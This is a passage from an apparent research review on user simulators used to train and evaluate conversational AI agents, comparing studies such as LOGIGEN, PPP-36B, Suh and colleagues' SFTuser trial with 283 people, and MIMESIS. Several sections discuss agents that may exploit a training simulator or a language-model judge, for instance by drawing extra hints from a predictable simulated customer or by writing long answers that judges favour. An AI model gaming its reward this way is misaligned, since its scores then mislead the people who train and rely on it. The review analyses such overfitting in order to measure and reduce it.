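Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and a positive $A_i$ makes the agent's choices in that attempt more likely. If the customer behaves almost identically each time, the differences in reward come mainly from the agent's choices, so the algorithm credits the right ones more often. The low-temperature agent might therefore have earned more reward in training even without exploiting the simulator.

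### What temperature changes and what it leaves alone

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 raises every probability to the tenth power, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. Three possible first words with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%, so the simulated customer almost always begins its reply with the same word.

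Low temperature also magnifies the effect of the agent's wording. Suppose the customer's first word determines whether a hint follows, and a small change to the agent's question raises the chance of the word that leads to a hint from 45% to 55% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the same change raises it from 12% to 88%. A learning algorithm could easily miss a 10-point difference among the other reasons dialogues succeed or fail, but it would hardly miss a 76-point difference. This may be why the low-temperature agent overfitted and the other did not, at least within the length of the experiment.

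Temperature does not change which reply is most likely, though. If DeepSeek-V3.2 gives in 99% of the time when an agent asks twice, the agent can rely on that at either temperature. A higher temperature also leaves the customer's script, knowledge and willingness to cooperate unchanged, so it does little about missing coverage. The learned restaurant customer of 2018 sampled words at their learned probabilities, in effect at temperature 1, and policies trained on it still got worse with an unseen user as training went on.

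LOGIGEN calls adjusting the temperature only an initial step. It also suggests using several language models to play the customers, adding random interruptions and varying the customers' personalities. It tests only two temperatures, so it isn't clear how low the setting can go before the problem starts, or whether a setting above 1 would help further before the replies stopped making sense.

### What the curves cannot show

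The experiment shows overfitting, but the explanation that the agent learned to draw extra hints out of the simulated customer is a guess. The paper's appendix includes the customer's instructions, a full script and the database rules, but no conversation in which the agent does this.

Other explanations would produce similar curves. The agent's messages may have drifted into odd or clipped wording that DeepSeek-V3.2 still understood but GPT-4.1 did not. Or DeepSeek-V3.2 may have tended to volunteer certain details, so the agent gradually stopped asking for them and then failed when GPT-4.1 left them out. The second case is closer to missing coverage, because the agent would have lost a useful habit during long training with one simulated customer.

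The researchers could partly separate these explanations by counting how many details the customer reveals per question over training. If the agent had learned to extract hints, the count would rise with DeepSeek-V3.2 but not with GPT-4.1. If it had merely stopped asking, it would ask fewer questions with both models.

The agent was also tested with only one unseen customer, GPT-4.1, so part of the decline could come from a peculiarity of that model. The curves have no margins of error, and the paper describes only one run at each temperature, so the pattern is credible but the size of the decline is uncertain.

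### The headline score came from the training simulator

LOGIGEN's main result is that its finished agent, LOGIGEN-32B, succeeds in 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks. The agent first imitated about 3,000 successful dialogues, then trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer at temperature 1.0, the safer of the two settings. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the customer in the test, while GPT-4.1 played the customer for several rival agents. These include MUA-RL-32B, which is similar in size and was also trained by reinforcement learning.

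| Agent | Customer in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LOGIGEN-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, before LOGIGEN's training | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% |
| MUA-RL-32B | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% |

The comparison with Qwen3-32B, which shows a gain of 38.8 points, is fair in that both agents had the same customer, though some of the gain may be specific to DeepSeek-V3.2. In the comparisons with GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and MUA-RL-32B, both the agent and the customer differ.

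*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success as the agent on τ-bench retail tasks differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. LOGIGEN-32B leads Qwen3-Max by 7.5 points, so a different customer could account for the whole lead. Its 32.5-point lead over MUA-RL-32B is probably too large to explain this way.

Agents' rankings may change less than their scores when a different language model plays the customer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emotional customers, made such a switch and found that the scores changed but the same four models stayed on top. This finding may not apply to LOGIGEN-32B, because those four are general-purpose models and LOGIGEN-32B was trained with the same simulated customer that tested it. Testing the finished agent with GPT-4.1 as the customer would have shown whether its score depended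 on the customer it trained with. The researchers used GPT-4.1 for the temperature experiment but report no such score for LOGIGEN-32B.

### An agent that barely changed with other models

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, November 2025), which appeared a few months before LOGIGEN, reported a much better result with a single training simulator. Its agent, PPP-36B, has to find which functions in a large program need changing to fix a bug. The agent starts with a vague report that averages 11 words and can question a simulated user who has the full report of about 194 words. GPT-5-Nano played the user in training.

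The reward has three parts. Productivity measures how well the agent's list of functions matches the correct one. Proactivity gives a small bonus if the full report contains the answer to every question the agent asks, and subtracts 0.1 or 0.5 points for each question that requires more effort from the user. Personalization rewards the agent for respecting the user's preferences, such as answering only multiple-choice questions.

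Sun and colleagues then tested the finished agent with four other models as the user:

| User in the test | Productivity | Proactivity | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano (training simulator) | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |
| GPT-5 | 58.06 | 89.45 | 83.25 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 56.66 | 85.55 | 83.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.65 | 86.90 | 95.88 |
| GPT-4o | 54.66 | 74.85 | 92.12 |

They conclude that performance varies only slightly. This holds for productivity, where three of the four changes are negative and the largest drop is 1.6 points. The untrained model scored 38.59 with GPT-5-Nano, and training added 17.67 points. Most of that gain probably carries over to the other simulated users, unless the untrained model would also have scored much higher with them. The table has no scores for the untrained model with those users or for agents trained with them, so the losses from mismatch are unknown.

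The other two scores vary by 13 to 15 points. They are harder to interpret because the simulated user also does much of the grading. It rates the effort each question takes and, for 14 of the 20 preferences, judges whether the agent followed them. With GPT-5 as the user, personalization fell by 6 points. The agent may have followed the preferences less well, or GPT-5 may grade more strictly.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain why PPP-36B held up and the low-temperature LOGIGEN agent did not.

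The length of training may matter most. PPP-36B trained for 200 steps, while the LOGIGEN agent's retail score with GPT-4.1 kept rising until step 600 or later. A LOGIGEN run that ended at step 200 would have shown no decline either. Sun and colleagues tested only the finished agent with the other users, so their table would not show a fall from an earlier peak.

PPP-36B also relies less on its user. It asks about 1.2 questions per task and does the rest by searching the code. In the dialogues LOGIGEN collected for imitation, the customer speaks about nine times per dialogue, so an agent has many more chances to pick up one model's habits.

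The user in PPP's training, played by GPT-5-Nano, was also less uniform, because Sun and colleagues gave it twelve sets of preferences. One user answers "I don't know" to anything except a multiple-choice question, another answers only at the beginning, and a third dislikes questions altogether. No single way of asking works with all of them. LOGIGEN's scripts also give customers different personalities, but they penalize an agent less directly for always asking the same way.

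All five of PPP's simulated users are OpenAI models and may share habits, whereas the LOGIGEN test switched from a DeepSeek model to an OpenAI one. All five can also see the complete bug report, so an agent that learned to ask "What exactly happened?" and copy the answer would do well with each of them. The proactivity penalty would not discourage this, because PPP counts a question that the full report answers as low effort.

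A study with 33 programmers didn't remove this advantage, because participants could see the full report and even the correct fix. They rated PPP-36B higher than the untrained model overall, 3.75 to 3.45, but the two solved nearly the same share of problems, 71% and 70%. Some participants complained that PPP-36B repeated itself when they couldn't give it the details it asked for.

### Other transfers between language models

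*UserRL* (2025) also reports good transfer. Its agents trained on five kinds of task, including travel planning and persuasion, with the open model Qwen3-32B as the user, and were tested with GPT-4o as the user. The smaller agent averaged 0.53 over eight kinds of task, compared with 0.29 for the untrained model. Agents that trained with GPT-4o generally did better, which could be because they had learned its habits or because GPT-4o is a more capable user.

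However, all of these agents had already learned from GPT-4o before reinforcement learning. They had imitated dialogues in which it played both the agent and the user, about 1,000 for each kind of training task. Some of the gain may come from that stage.

The same researchers replaced GPT-4o with people in two guessing games. In one, the smaller agent's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78. GPT-4o usually answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and offered clues, such as that an event happened in the past but not very long ago. Real users may also give hints, so an agent that has learned to invite them is not always exploiting a simulator.

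In τ-Emotion-Bench, success depended more on the tasks than on which model simulated the customer. With the second customer model, one of the agents trained for the benchmark succeeded in 76.1% of tasks in the four domains it had trained on and 27.1% in the other six. Tests with the first customer model had shown the same pattern.

*Not Every User Says It All* has a small train-test matrix for two sizes of the same OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers trained one agent with each as the customer on τ²-bench retail tasks and tested both agents twice, after four passes through the training tasks and after eight:

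| Testing simulator | Passes | Trained with 20b | Trained with 120b | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 41.2% | 37.3% | 3.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 36.3% | 45.1% | 8.8 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 43.1% | 46.1% | −3.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.0 points |

Here the advantage of training with the test customer disappeared with more training, the opposite of what happened in LOGIGEN. But the test had only 34 tasks, and the scores varied by 3 to 10 points from one round to the next, so both the early advantage and its disappearance could be due to chance. The training was also short, at 5,120 dialogues (40 steps of 128). If the temperature experiment used the same batches as the main LOGIGEN run, its agent had held over 300,000 dialogues before its retail score with GPT-4.1 began to fall.

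## Changing only the training simulator and then testing with 283 people

The language-model experiments described so far are hard to compare because they differ in task, reward and training length as well as simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulator, then asked 283 people to choose between the resulting assistants. People preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real conversations. They had no clear preference between the untrained assistant and one trained with a role-played user, although every simulator in the study gave the trained one much higher scores.

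### Four simulated users for one assistant

The assistant is a general chatbot, so there is no booking or database to check at the end of a conversation. The main experiments start from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and the researchers repeated them with a version half that size. The tasks come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations in which people used ChatGPT models for their own purposes. Another language model read each conversation and summarised what the person wanted, such as turning a website into a PDF. The simulated user works from this summary, called the intent.

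The four training simulators all run on the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- RPuser1 plays the user from a prompt and writes every message itself.
- RPuser2 has the same prompt, but its first message is the one the real person sent.
- RPuser3 adds personas to RPuser2. In each conversation it is an ordinary user, an impatient one, a careless typist, or one who asks for things the assistant can't do and wanders off the subject.
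- SFTuser is a learned simulator, which the researchers fine-tuned on the user's side of 268,636 WildChat conversations. It also starts from the real first message and writes the rest.

SFTuser follows the training method of *Flipping the Dialogue*. It learns to predict each word of the person's messages from the intent and the conversation so far, and to predict when the person leaves.

The role-playing prompt already instructs the model to behave realistically by putting in little effort, being vague at the beginning and making occasional mistakes. A lack of instructions about how people behave therefore doesn't fully explain SFTuser's advantage over the other simulators.

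### The reward and the training

After each reply, two language models read the intent and the conversation, then score the reply's helpfulness from 0 to 10 based on whether it addresses the intent, is useful and is clear. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares five conversations that start from the same intent. With RPuser3, the simulated user has the same persona in all five. Otherwise, a conversation with the impatient user could score lower than one with the ordinary user even if the assistant's replies were equally good.

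Each training run lasted about 300 steps of 320 conversations, or nearly 100,000 conversations of up to five turns. The researchers trained only one assistant for each combination of simulator and starting model, so the error margins below account for the choice of test cases but not for random variation between training runs. The main simulators ranked in the same order with both starting models, which makes chance a less likely explanation for that order.

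### Scores with unseen simulators

The researchers tested the assistants on held-out WildChat intents, using different judge models from those in training. They also added a fifth simulator, SFTuser2, which they had fine-tuned on separate WildChat conversations and had not used to train any assistant. Scores are out of 100, with 95% margins of ±0.2 to ±0.4:

| Testing simulator | Untrained | Trained on RPuser1 | Trained on RPuser2 | Trained on RPuser3 | Trained on SFTuser |
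|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPuser1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| RPuser2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| RPuser3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| SFTuser | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| SFTuser2 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained on SFTuser has the highest score in every row, although its lead with RPuser1 is too small to matter. The mismatch losses are:

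| Testing simulator | Trained on RPuser1 | Trained on RPuser2 | Trained on RPuser3 | Trained on SFTuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPuser1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| RPuser2 | 3.9 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| RPuser3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0 | −1.0 |
| SFTuser | 9.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 0 |

SFTuser2 has no mismatch losses because no assistant was trained on it. When tested with SFTuser2, the three assistants trained on role-played users score 9.8, 8.1 and 6.0 points below the one trained on SFTuser.

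Suh and colleagues warn against comparing scores between rows, because judges give higher scores when the user is cooperative. For example, the assistant trained on RPuser1 scores 88.5 with that simulator but 72.9 with SFTuser, a transfer drop of 15.6 points. Of those points, 6.0 are due to SFTuser being a harder user, and the other 9.6 are mismatch loss.

The assistants trained on role-played users all did better than the untrained assistant with every simulator, so their claim that these assistants fail to generalise is too strong. With SFTuser2, for example, the assistant trained on RPuser1 gained 11.9 points, a little over half of the 21.7 gained by the one trained on SFTuser.

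Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants trained on SFTuser and RPuser2 turn by turn. The gap between them hardly changed over the conversation when RPuser2 played the user. When SFTuser played the user, both assistants got worse as the conversation went on, and the one trained on RPuser2 declined much faster.

### The test with people

The researchers recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and randomly assigned each person to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic from a list, such as learning a language as an adult, and answered a few questions about it, such as who the readers would be. This was meant to give them a real purpose of their own instead of a script.

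After a practice round, each participant had a conversation of at least five turns with two of three unnamed assistants: the untrained one, the one trained on RPuser1 and the one trained on SFTuser. Both assistants answered every message, and their answers appeared side by side in random positions. The participant chose the better answer and explained the choice in at least 12 words, and the conversation continued from that answer. Participants took a median of 78 seconds to write a message and 128 seconds to choose.

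At least 90 participants saw each pair of assistants, which gives at least 450 choices per pair. The win rate counts a tie as half a win. One person's choices are not independent, so the researchers computed the margins by resampling whole conversations.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SFTuser vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained on SFTuser vs trained on RPuser1 | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |
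| Trained on RPuser1 vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |

The advantage of training on SFTuser is about four standard errors in the first comparison and nearly as many in the second, so it is very unlikely to be due to which participants happened to be chosen. The advantage is modest, since an assistant with a 58% win rate still loses about two times in five. Training on RPuser1 had no detectable effect, but the interval extends to a win rate of nearly 55%, so a small benefit is still possible.

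The win rate of the assistant trained on SFTuser stayed above 50% against both rivals at every turn and tended to rise as the conversation went on. Participants often called its answers personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained on RPuser1 but often complained that it was stiff and relied on bullet points. Participants sometimes chose the untrained assistant because it was brief.

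The design probably understates differences in how well the assistants manage a conversation. If one assistant asks a useful question and the participant chooses that reply, both assistants receive the participant's answer, so the other benefits from a question it didn't ask.

### Where the simulators and the people disagreed

All five simulators ranked the assistant trained on SFTuser first, and so did people. The simulators differed in how clearly they showed it. RPuser1 put this assistant only 0.2 points ahead of the one trained on RPuser1, while SFTuser2 put it 9.8 points ahead. A developer who had tested only with RPuser1 would have called the two assistants equal. (Scores with RPuser1 may simply be near their ceiling, since all four trained assistants get between 87.6 and 88.7.)

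The simulators scored the assistant trained on RPuser1 between 11.9 and 20.0 points above the untrained one, but people saw no clear difference between the two. Even SFTuser2, which was trained on real conversations and had not been used to train any of the assistants, overrated the RPuser1-trained assistant.

The simulated users may not be the cause, because the human trial also replaced the language models that scored the replies in every cell of the matrix. The test judges differed from the training judges, but an assistant that had learned to write answers that language models rate highly would probably have scored well with both sets. Suh and colleagues mention that such judges are known to favor long answers, and the participants' complaints about stiff, bullet-heavy replies fit this explanation. A cross-simulator test can't detect this problem because it affects every cell. Having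 the judges score the participants' conversations would show how far their scores differ from people's. The tasks also differed, because the participants only wrote texts while the simulated users had all kinds of requests.

A benchmark without a simulated user came closer to the human result. WildBench has 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations, each with a checklist of things a good answer should contain. The assistant writes one reply, and three language models vote on each item. The assistant trained on RPuser1 beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons, with an interval from 52.7 to 58.1. This gain is much smaller than in the simulator tests, and its interval overlaps with the one from the human test.

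The human trial also does not show how good a role-played user can be, because RPuser1 was the weakest of the three role-playing simulators and no participant used an assistant trained on RPuser2 or RPuser3. Unlike RPuser1, SFTuser starts with a real message, and it also writes more realistic replies. Some of the 57.3% win rate may come from the real openings alone.

In the matrix, adding real openings to RPuser1's prompt cuts the mismatch loss on SFTuser by more than half, from 9.6 to 4.3 points. But on SFTuser2, it closes only 1.7 of the 9.8 points between the assistant trained on RPuser1 and the one trained on SFTuser.

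### What a real user does differently

Suh and colleagues attribute the result to role-played users being too cooperative, orderly and predictable, whereas SFTuser withholds information and is often ambiguous.

In one WildChat conversation from SFTuser's training data, for example, the person opens with "To make the following website as an PDF", and the assistant replies with a list of steps. The person asks, "Can you do that for me?" The assistant apologises and explains that it is only a text-based program, and the person leaves.

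As an invented example, a role-played user with the same intent might thank the assistant for the steps, say which browser it uses and ask about the second step. The assistant could do well with this user by answering each clear question. To satisfy the real person, it would have had to guess from the garbled first message that they wanted the job done for them, and immediately say what it could and couldn't do.

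*Flipping the Dialogue* compares two user simulators on the same coding problem, with GPT-4o as the assistant both times. When GPT-4o also played the user, it stated the problem simply and the assistant solved it. When the fine-tuned simulator UserLM-8b played the user, it described the problem correctly but in different words, and the assistant failed.

SFTuser matched real WildBench users more closely than the role-playing simulators did in message length, typing errors, punctuation, sentiment and meaning. The largest difference was in when they ended conversations. The role-playing simulators almost never did, so an assistant in training nearly always got another turn, however poor its last reply was. Neither type was clearly better on word length, capital letters or parts of speech. Those three measures would also have been poor guides for choosing a training simulator. Word length and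 capitalisation, for example, did not track how well the trained assistants did on WildBench.

Suh and colleagues give two reasons for the poor transfer: SFTuser exposes the assistant to a wider range of behaviour, and assistants trained on role-played users become specialised in those users' habits. This report calls the first problem missing coverage, and the second is exploitation or something close to it. The matrix supports the first reason better. An assistant that had learned tricks for RPuser3 should beat every other assistant with RPuser3, but the one trained on SFTuser scores a point higher with that simulator and is also ahead with RPuser2. Assistants trained on role-played users are apparently not especially good with them and have just had less practice with difficult conversations, which would also explain why they fall further behind at later turns with SFTuser.

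### Personas, larger models and no simulator at all

Two simple improvements, real openings and personas, each helped a little. With the smaller starting model, the untrained assistant satisfied 33.5% of WildBench's checklist items. Training raised this to 36.1% with RPuser1, 37.8% with RPuser2, 39.1% with RPuser3 and 42.9% with SFTuser. Real openings and personas together closed 3.0 points of the 6.8-point gap between RPuser1 and SFTuser. Their separate gains, 1.7 and 1.3 points, are not much larger than the margin of 0.9 on each figure, and the head-to-head advantage of RPuser3 over RPuser2 was not significant (52.2%, ±2.8).

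A larger model for the simulator helped mainly when the researchers fine-tuned it. These results are for the 3-billion-parameter assistant, which satisfied 51.1% of checklist items before training:

| Training simulator | Underlying model | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| RPuser3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 57.7% |
| RPuser3 | Qwen3-14B | 57.5% |
| RPuser3 | Qwen3-32B | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% |
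| Fine-tuned (SFTuser) | Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.8% |

Suh and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives significant gains with fine-tuned simulators but not with role-playing ones. They suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without sounding more like a person. This agrees with the finding in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulated users.

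The contrast is less sharp than the paper suggests. For fine-tuned simulators, only the step from 14 to 32 billion parameters made a significant difference, and the assistant trained on the larger one won 56.8% of comparisons. The same step between the two Qwen3 role-players gave a win rate of 53.3%, with a margin of 2.7 points, so by the usual test it is just significant too. The two win rates differ by 3.5 points, which is within their combined margin of about 3.9. The evidence is stronger that a larger model does not make up for the lack of fine-tuning, because the assistant trained on SFTuser won 57.4% of comparisons with the one trained on the 32-billion-parameter role-player.

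The researchers also trained an assistant without any simulator. It received real WildChat conversations up to some point and wrote the next reply, which the judges scored, and the conversation ended there. On WildBench it satisfied 61.0% of the checklist items, almost the same as the 61.5% for the assistant trained with SFTuser, and the two were even in head-to-head comparisons. The simulator-free assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-played users, with win rates from 57.3% to 63.0%.

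Training the assistant with a role-played user gave worse results than training it without a simulator. Most of the benefit of training with SFTuser may come from real human messages, which the assistant can read without a simulator. With SFTuser2 as the test user, the assistant trained without a simulator scored 80.9, a gain of 19.8 points, compared with 21.7 for the assistant trained with SFTuser.

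The assistant trained on SFTuser still led by 0.9 to 2.2 points with all five simulators. WildBench may hide this advantage because it tests a single reply to a fixed conversation, which is what the assistant trained without a simulator had practised. It can't measure the benefit of a question that helps two turns later. The human trial could have helped settle the matter, but it didn't include the assistant trained without a simulator.

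Fine-tuning the simulator helped much less in a later experiment. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with simulators built on the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 and tested it on WildBench. The assistant satisfied 28.8% of checklist items before training, 39.8% after training with a role-played user and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. The role-played user therefore produced 93% of the fine-tuned user's improvement. In Suh and colleagues' experiment with the same starting model, RPuser2 produced only 46% of SFTuser's improvement.

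Naous and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the earlier ones, and the effect is in the same direction. But the difference of 0.8 points is hardly larger than the spread of 0.7 between repeated tests of the assistant trained with the role-played user. The size of the simulators may explain the weaker result, since at 4 billion parameters they were smaller than any fine-tuned simulator in the original study. The reward and the WildBench judge also differed from the original study's. Naous and colleagues did not test the assistants with people, so the test with 283 participants remains the main evidence that the choice of simulator makes a noticeable difference to users.

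### When training changes the conversation

SFTuser learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it is used to train a different assistant, whose behavior changes during training. If that assistant starts asking three questions before giving any answer, which the recorded chatbots rarely did, SFTuser has few examples of how people react and may reply in ways no person would. Suh and colleagues warn that the assistant could learn to exploit those replies.

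Such errors can also build up. A five-turn conversation has one real message and four simulated ones. If each simulated message had a 5% chance of making the conversation unrealistic, about 19% of conversations would become unrealistic ($1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$).

The researchers suggest starting partway through a real conversation and simulating only the next turn or two. Errors then have fewer turns to build up, but an assistant trained on such short simulations may not learn to ask questions that only help later. Another option is to have people talk to the new assistant from time to time and retrain the simulator on what they say. This addresses the cause of the errors, but it brings back some of the human testing that simulators were supposed to replace.

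SFTuser's intents may make the problem worse because they are labels based on the whole completed conversation. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) analysed simulators fine-tuned on labels of this kind. Suppose a person asks for a poem, gets a very long one and asks for a shorter version. The intent may then read "wants a short poem", although the person only thought of length because the first poem was so long. A simulator that learns from this intent may ask a new assistant to shorten a poem that is already short.

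Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this bias makes the variance of evaluation results grow geometrically when the assistant changes. They propose fixing the user's instructions before the conversation starts or updating them at each step. It is hard to say how much the bias matters here, because their proof concerns testing, not training, and Suh and colleagues' conversations are short.

Role-played users don't solve the problem. *ConvApparel* (2026) collected conversations between shoppers and two recommendation agents, one good and one deliberately bad, to test how simulators respond to an unfamiliar agent. The simulators fitted to data adapted more realistically than the prompted simulator, though none was fully realistic.

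All the conversations in the study were in English and on open-ended subjects. Suh and colleagues would like to see the same comparison for customer-service agents like those in τ-bench, but they do not expect SFTuser to work there. It was trained on open-ended chats and is given only a short intent and the conversation so far. A τ-bench customer has to follow a specific task and a long set of instructions, so a realistic customer simulator would need recordings of people dealing with customer-service agents.

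## One agent recipe tested on nine unseen simulators

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares two training simulators for an agent that books trips, handles customer-service requests and plays guessing games. The researchers trained one version of the agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS-9B, a simulator they built from human conversations. They then tested both versions with nine other language models as the user, and the one trained with MIMESIS-9B had the higher average with all nine.

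### An agent that does better with simulated customers than with people

The argument for a new simulator starts with results on τ-bench, the airline and retail benchmark described earlier. Phan and colleagues report that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeds in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude-Opus-5 or Gemini-3.8-Flash plays the customer. With Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small models not trained to play users, the agent succeeds in only 47.6% and 48.7% of conversations. With every simulator trained for the role, its success rate is within 10.3 points of its rate with real users.

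A second measure, the expected calibration error, groups the tasks by difficulty and compares success rates within each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,|s_b - h_b|.$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of tasks in group $b$, and $s_b$ and $h_b$ are the success rates with simulated and human users. The three frontier models have errors of 0.188 to 0.208, which match their overall gaps of 18.8 to 20.8 points. The two figures can match only if the simulated customer was easier in every group, for hard and easy tasks alike. The error for MIMESIS-9B is 0.069, slightly less than the 0.081 between human participants.

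Phan and colleagues describe no new trial with people, and their 63.6% human figure seems to come from the human conversations in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *ODYSSIM* that the agent in that benchmark was GPT-5.2. If the 63.6% does come from those conversations, the comparison changes the agent as well as the user, and part of the gap may exist only because GPT-5.5 is the better agent.

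### How MIMESIS learns to play a user

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict the person's next message in 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. Suh and colleagues had trained SFTuser on WildChat in much the same way. As a side effect, the model largely stopped reasoning before it replied, because the conversations contain what people wrote but not what they were thinking. On one test task, its median reasoning fell from 540 words to 56 and its accuracy from 60.7% to 25.7%.

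To bring the reasoning back, the researchers used ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The simulator learned to write a similar private thought before each message, and the agent sees only the message. The finished 9B model scored 63.0% on the same test task, while a version that skipped this stage scored 36.0%.

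The last stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. One of them teaches 13 behaviours that GPT-5.6 had picked out of the ThoughtTrace conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Other users added requirements after the agent had made progress, refused to answer a clarifying question, contradicted themselves or dropped the subject. In each practice conversation the simulator plays a customer with one of these behaviours, or with none in a third of cases. A judge model scores how clearly the behaviour appears ($e$), whether it comes at a sensible moment ($p$), how natural the conversation is ($n$) and whether it fits the facts of the case ($c$):

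$$r = \frac{2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c}{5}.$$

The reward is halved if the simulator announces its behaviour instead of showing it. At first, the 9B model did this in 41% of its conversations, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...".

The formula puts little weight on the facts. A simulated customer who shows the behaviour perfectly but gets every fact wrong still earns 0.9, so this stage could produce users who are more difficult than real ones. One of the paper's examples seems to show this, with a customer who is a private person and wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. GPT-5.5 gave them as soon as the agent asked. MIMESIS-9B kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer.

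### The training method and its earlier result on simulators

The tasks and the training method come from *UserRL*, whose agents did well with GPT-4o after training with the cheaper Qwen3-32B. It has eight environments, and in each the agent can make up to three kinds of move: speak to the user, search for information or submit an answer. Five are for training:

- booking a trip that suits the user's preferences
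- τ-bench customer service
- a puzzle in which the agent uncovers the twist in a strange story
- persuading the user to change their mind
- working out a hidden rule that turns four numbers into one

The other three are only for testing. In these, the agent has to ask for the details missing from a vague request, guess what the user is thinking of, or answer questions with a web search.

The environments award points during the conversation, and the total counts early points for more:

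$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j, \qquad \gamma = 0.8.$$

A point earned in the first turn counts in full, and one earned in the fourth counts as 0.51 of a point. The GRPO algorithm then compares eight attempts at the same task. An agent with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.565 over the eight environments when trained with this scoring, compared with 0.508 when trained with a plain sum of the points.

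*UserRL* suggests that the advantage of training with GPT-4o may have come partly from testing with GPT-4o too. Phan and colleagues' test avoids this problem because neither training simulator is among the nine test users. In that test, GPT-5.5 was the worse simulator to train with, although it is the more capable general model.

### Scores with the nine users

Both agents started from the open model Qwen3-8B and trained for 100 steps of 512 conversations, or 51,200 in all. A third agent trained with MIMESIS-9B and a coaching method, in which another model turns the simulator's private thought and next message into advice on the agent's last reply, and training then favours the words in that reply that the advice supports. These are the average scores, with points multiplied by 100:

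| Test user | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS-9B | Gain over GPT-5.5 | MIMESIS-9B and coaching | Further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 19.42 | 26.85 | 31.10 | 4.25 | 32.39 | 1.29 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 16.08 | 25.75 | 27.21 | 1.46 | 29.78 | 2.57 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 18.47 | 26.53 | 29.73 | 3.20 | 30.97 | 1.24 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 18.51 | 26.33 | 30.88 | 4.55 | 31.09 | 0.21 |
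| Kimi-K3 | 17.06 | 24.51 | 28.21 | 3.70 | 29.92 | 1.71 |
| Ditto-8B | 19.53 | 27.59 | 29.76 | 2.17 | 32.08 | 2.32 |
| Osim-8B | 19.84 | 25.68 | 29.27 | 3.59 | 29.72 | 0.45 |
| HumanLM-8B | 18.40 | 26.96 | 30.67 | 3.71 | 32.53 | 1.86 |
| Sotopia-7B | 19.12 | 24.72 | 29.00 | 4.28 | 31.35 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 18.49 | 26.10 | 29.54 | 3.43 | 31.09 | 1.56 |

With the user held fixed in each row, training with GPT-5.5 added an average of 7.6 points, a little over two thirds of the 11.0 added by training with MIMESIS-9B.

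Phan and colleagues report no scores with GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS-9B as the test user, so the transfer drops and mismatch losses are unknown. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 may have overfitted to it, or it may have learned less.

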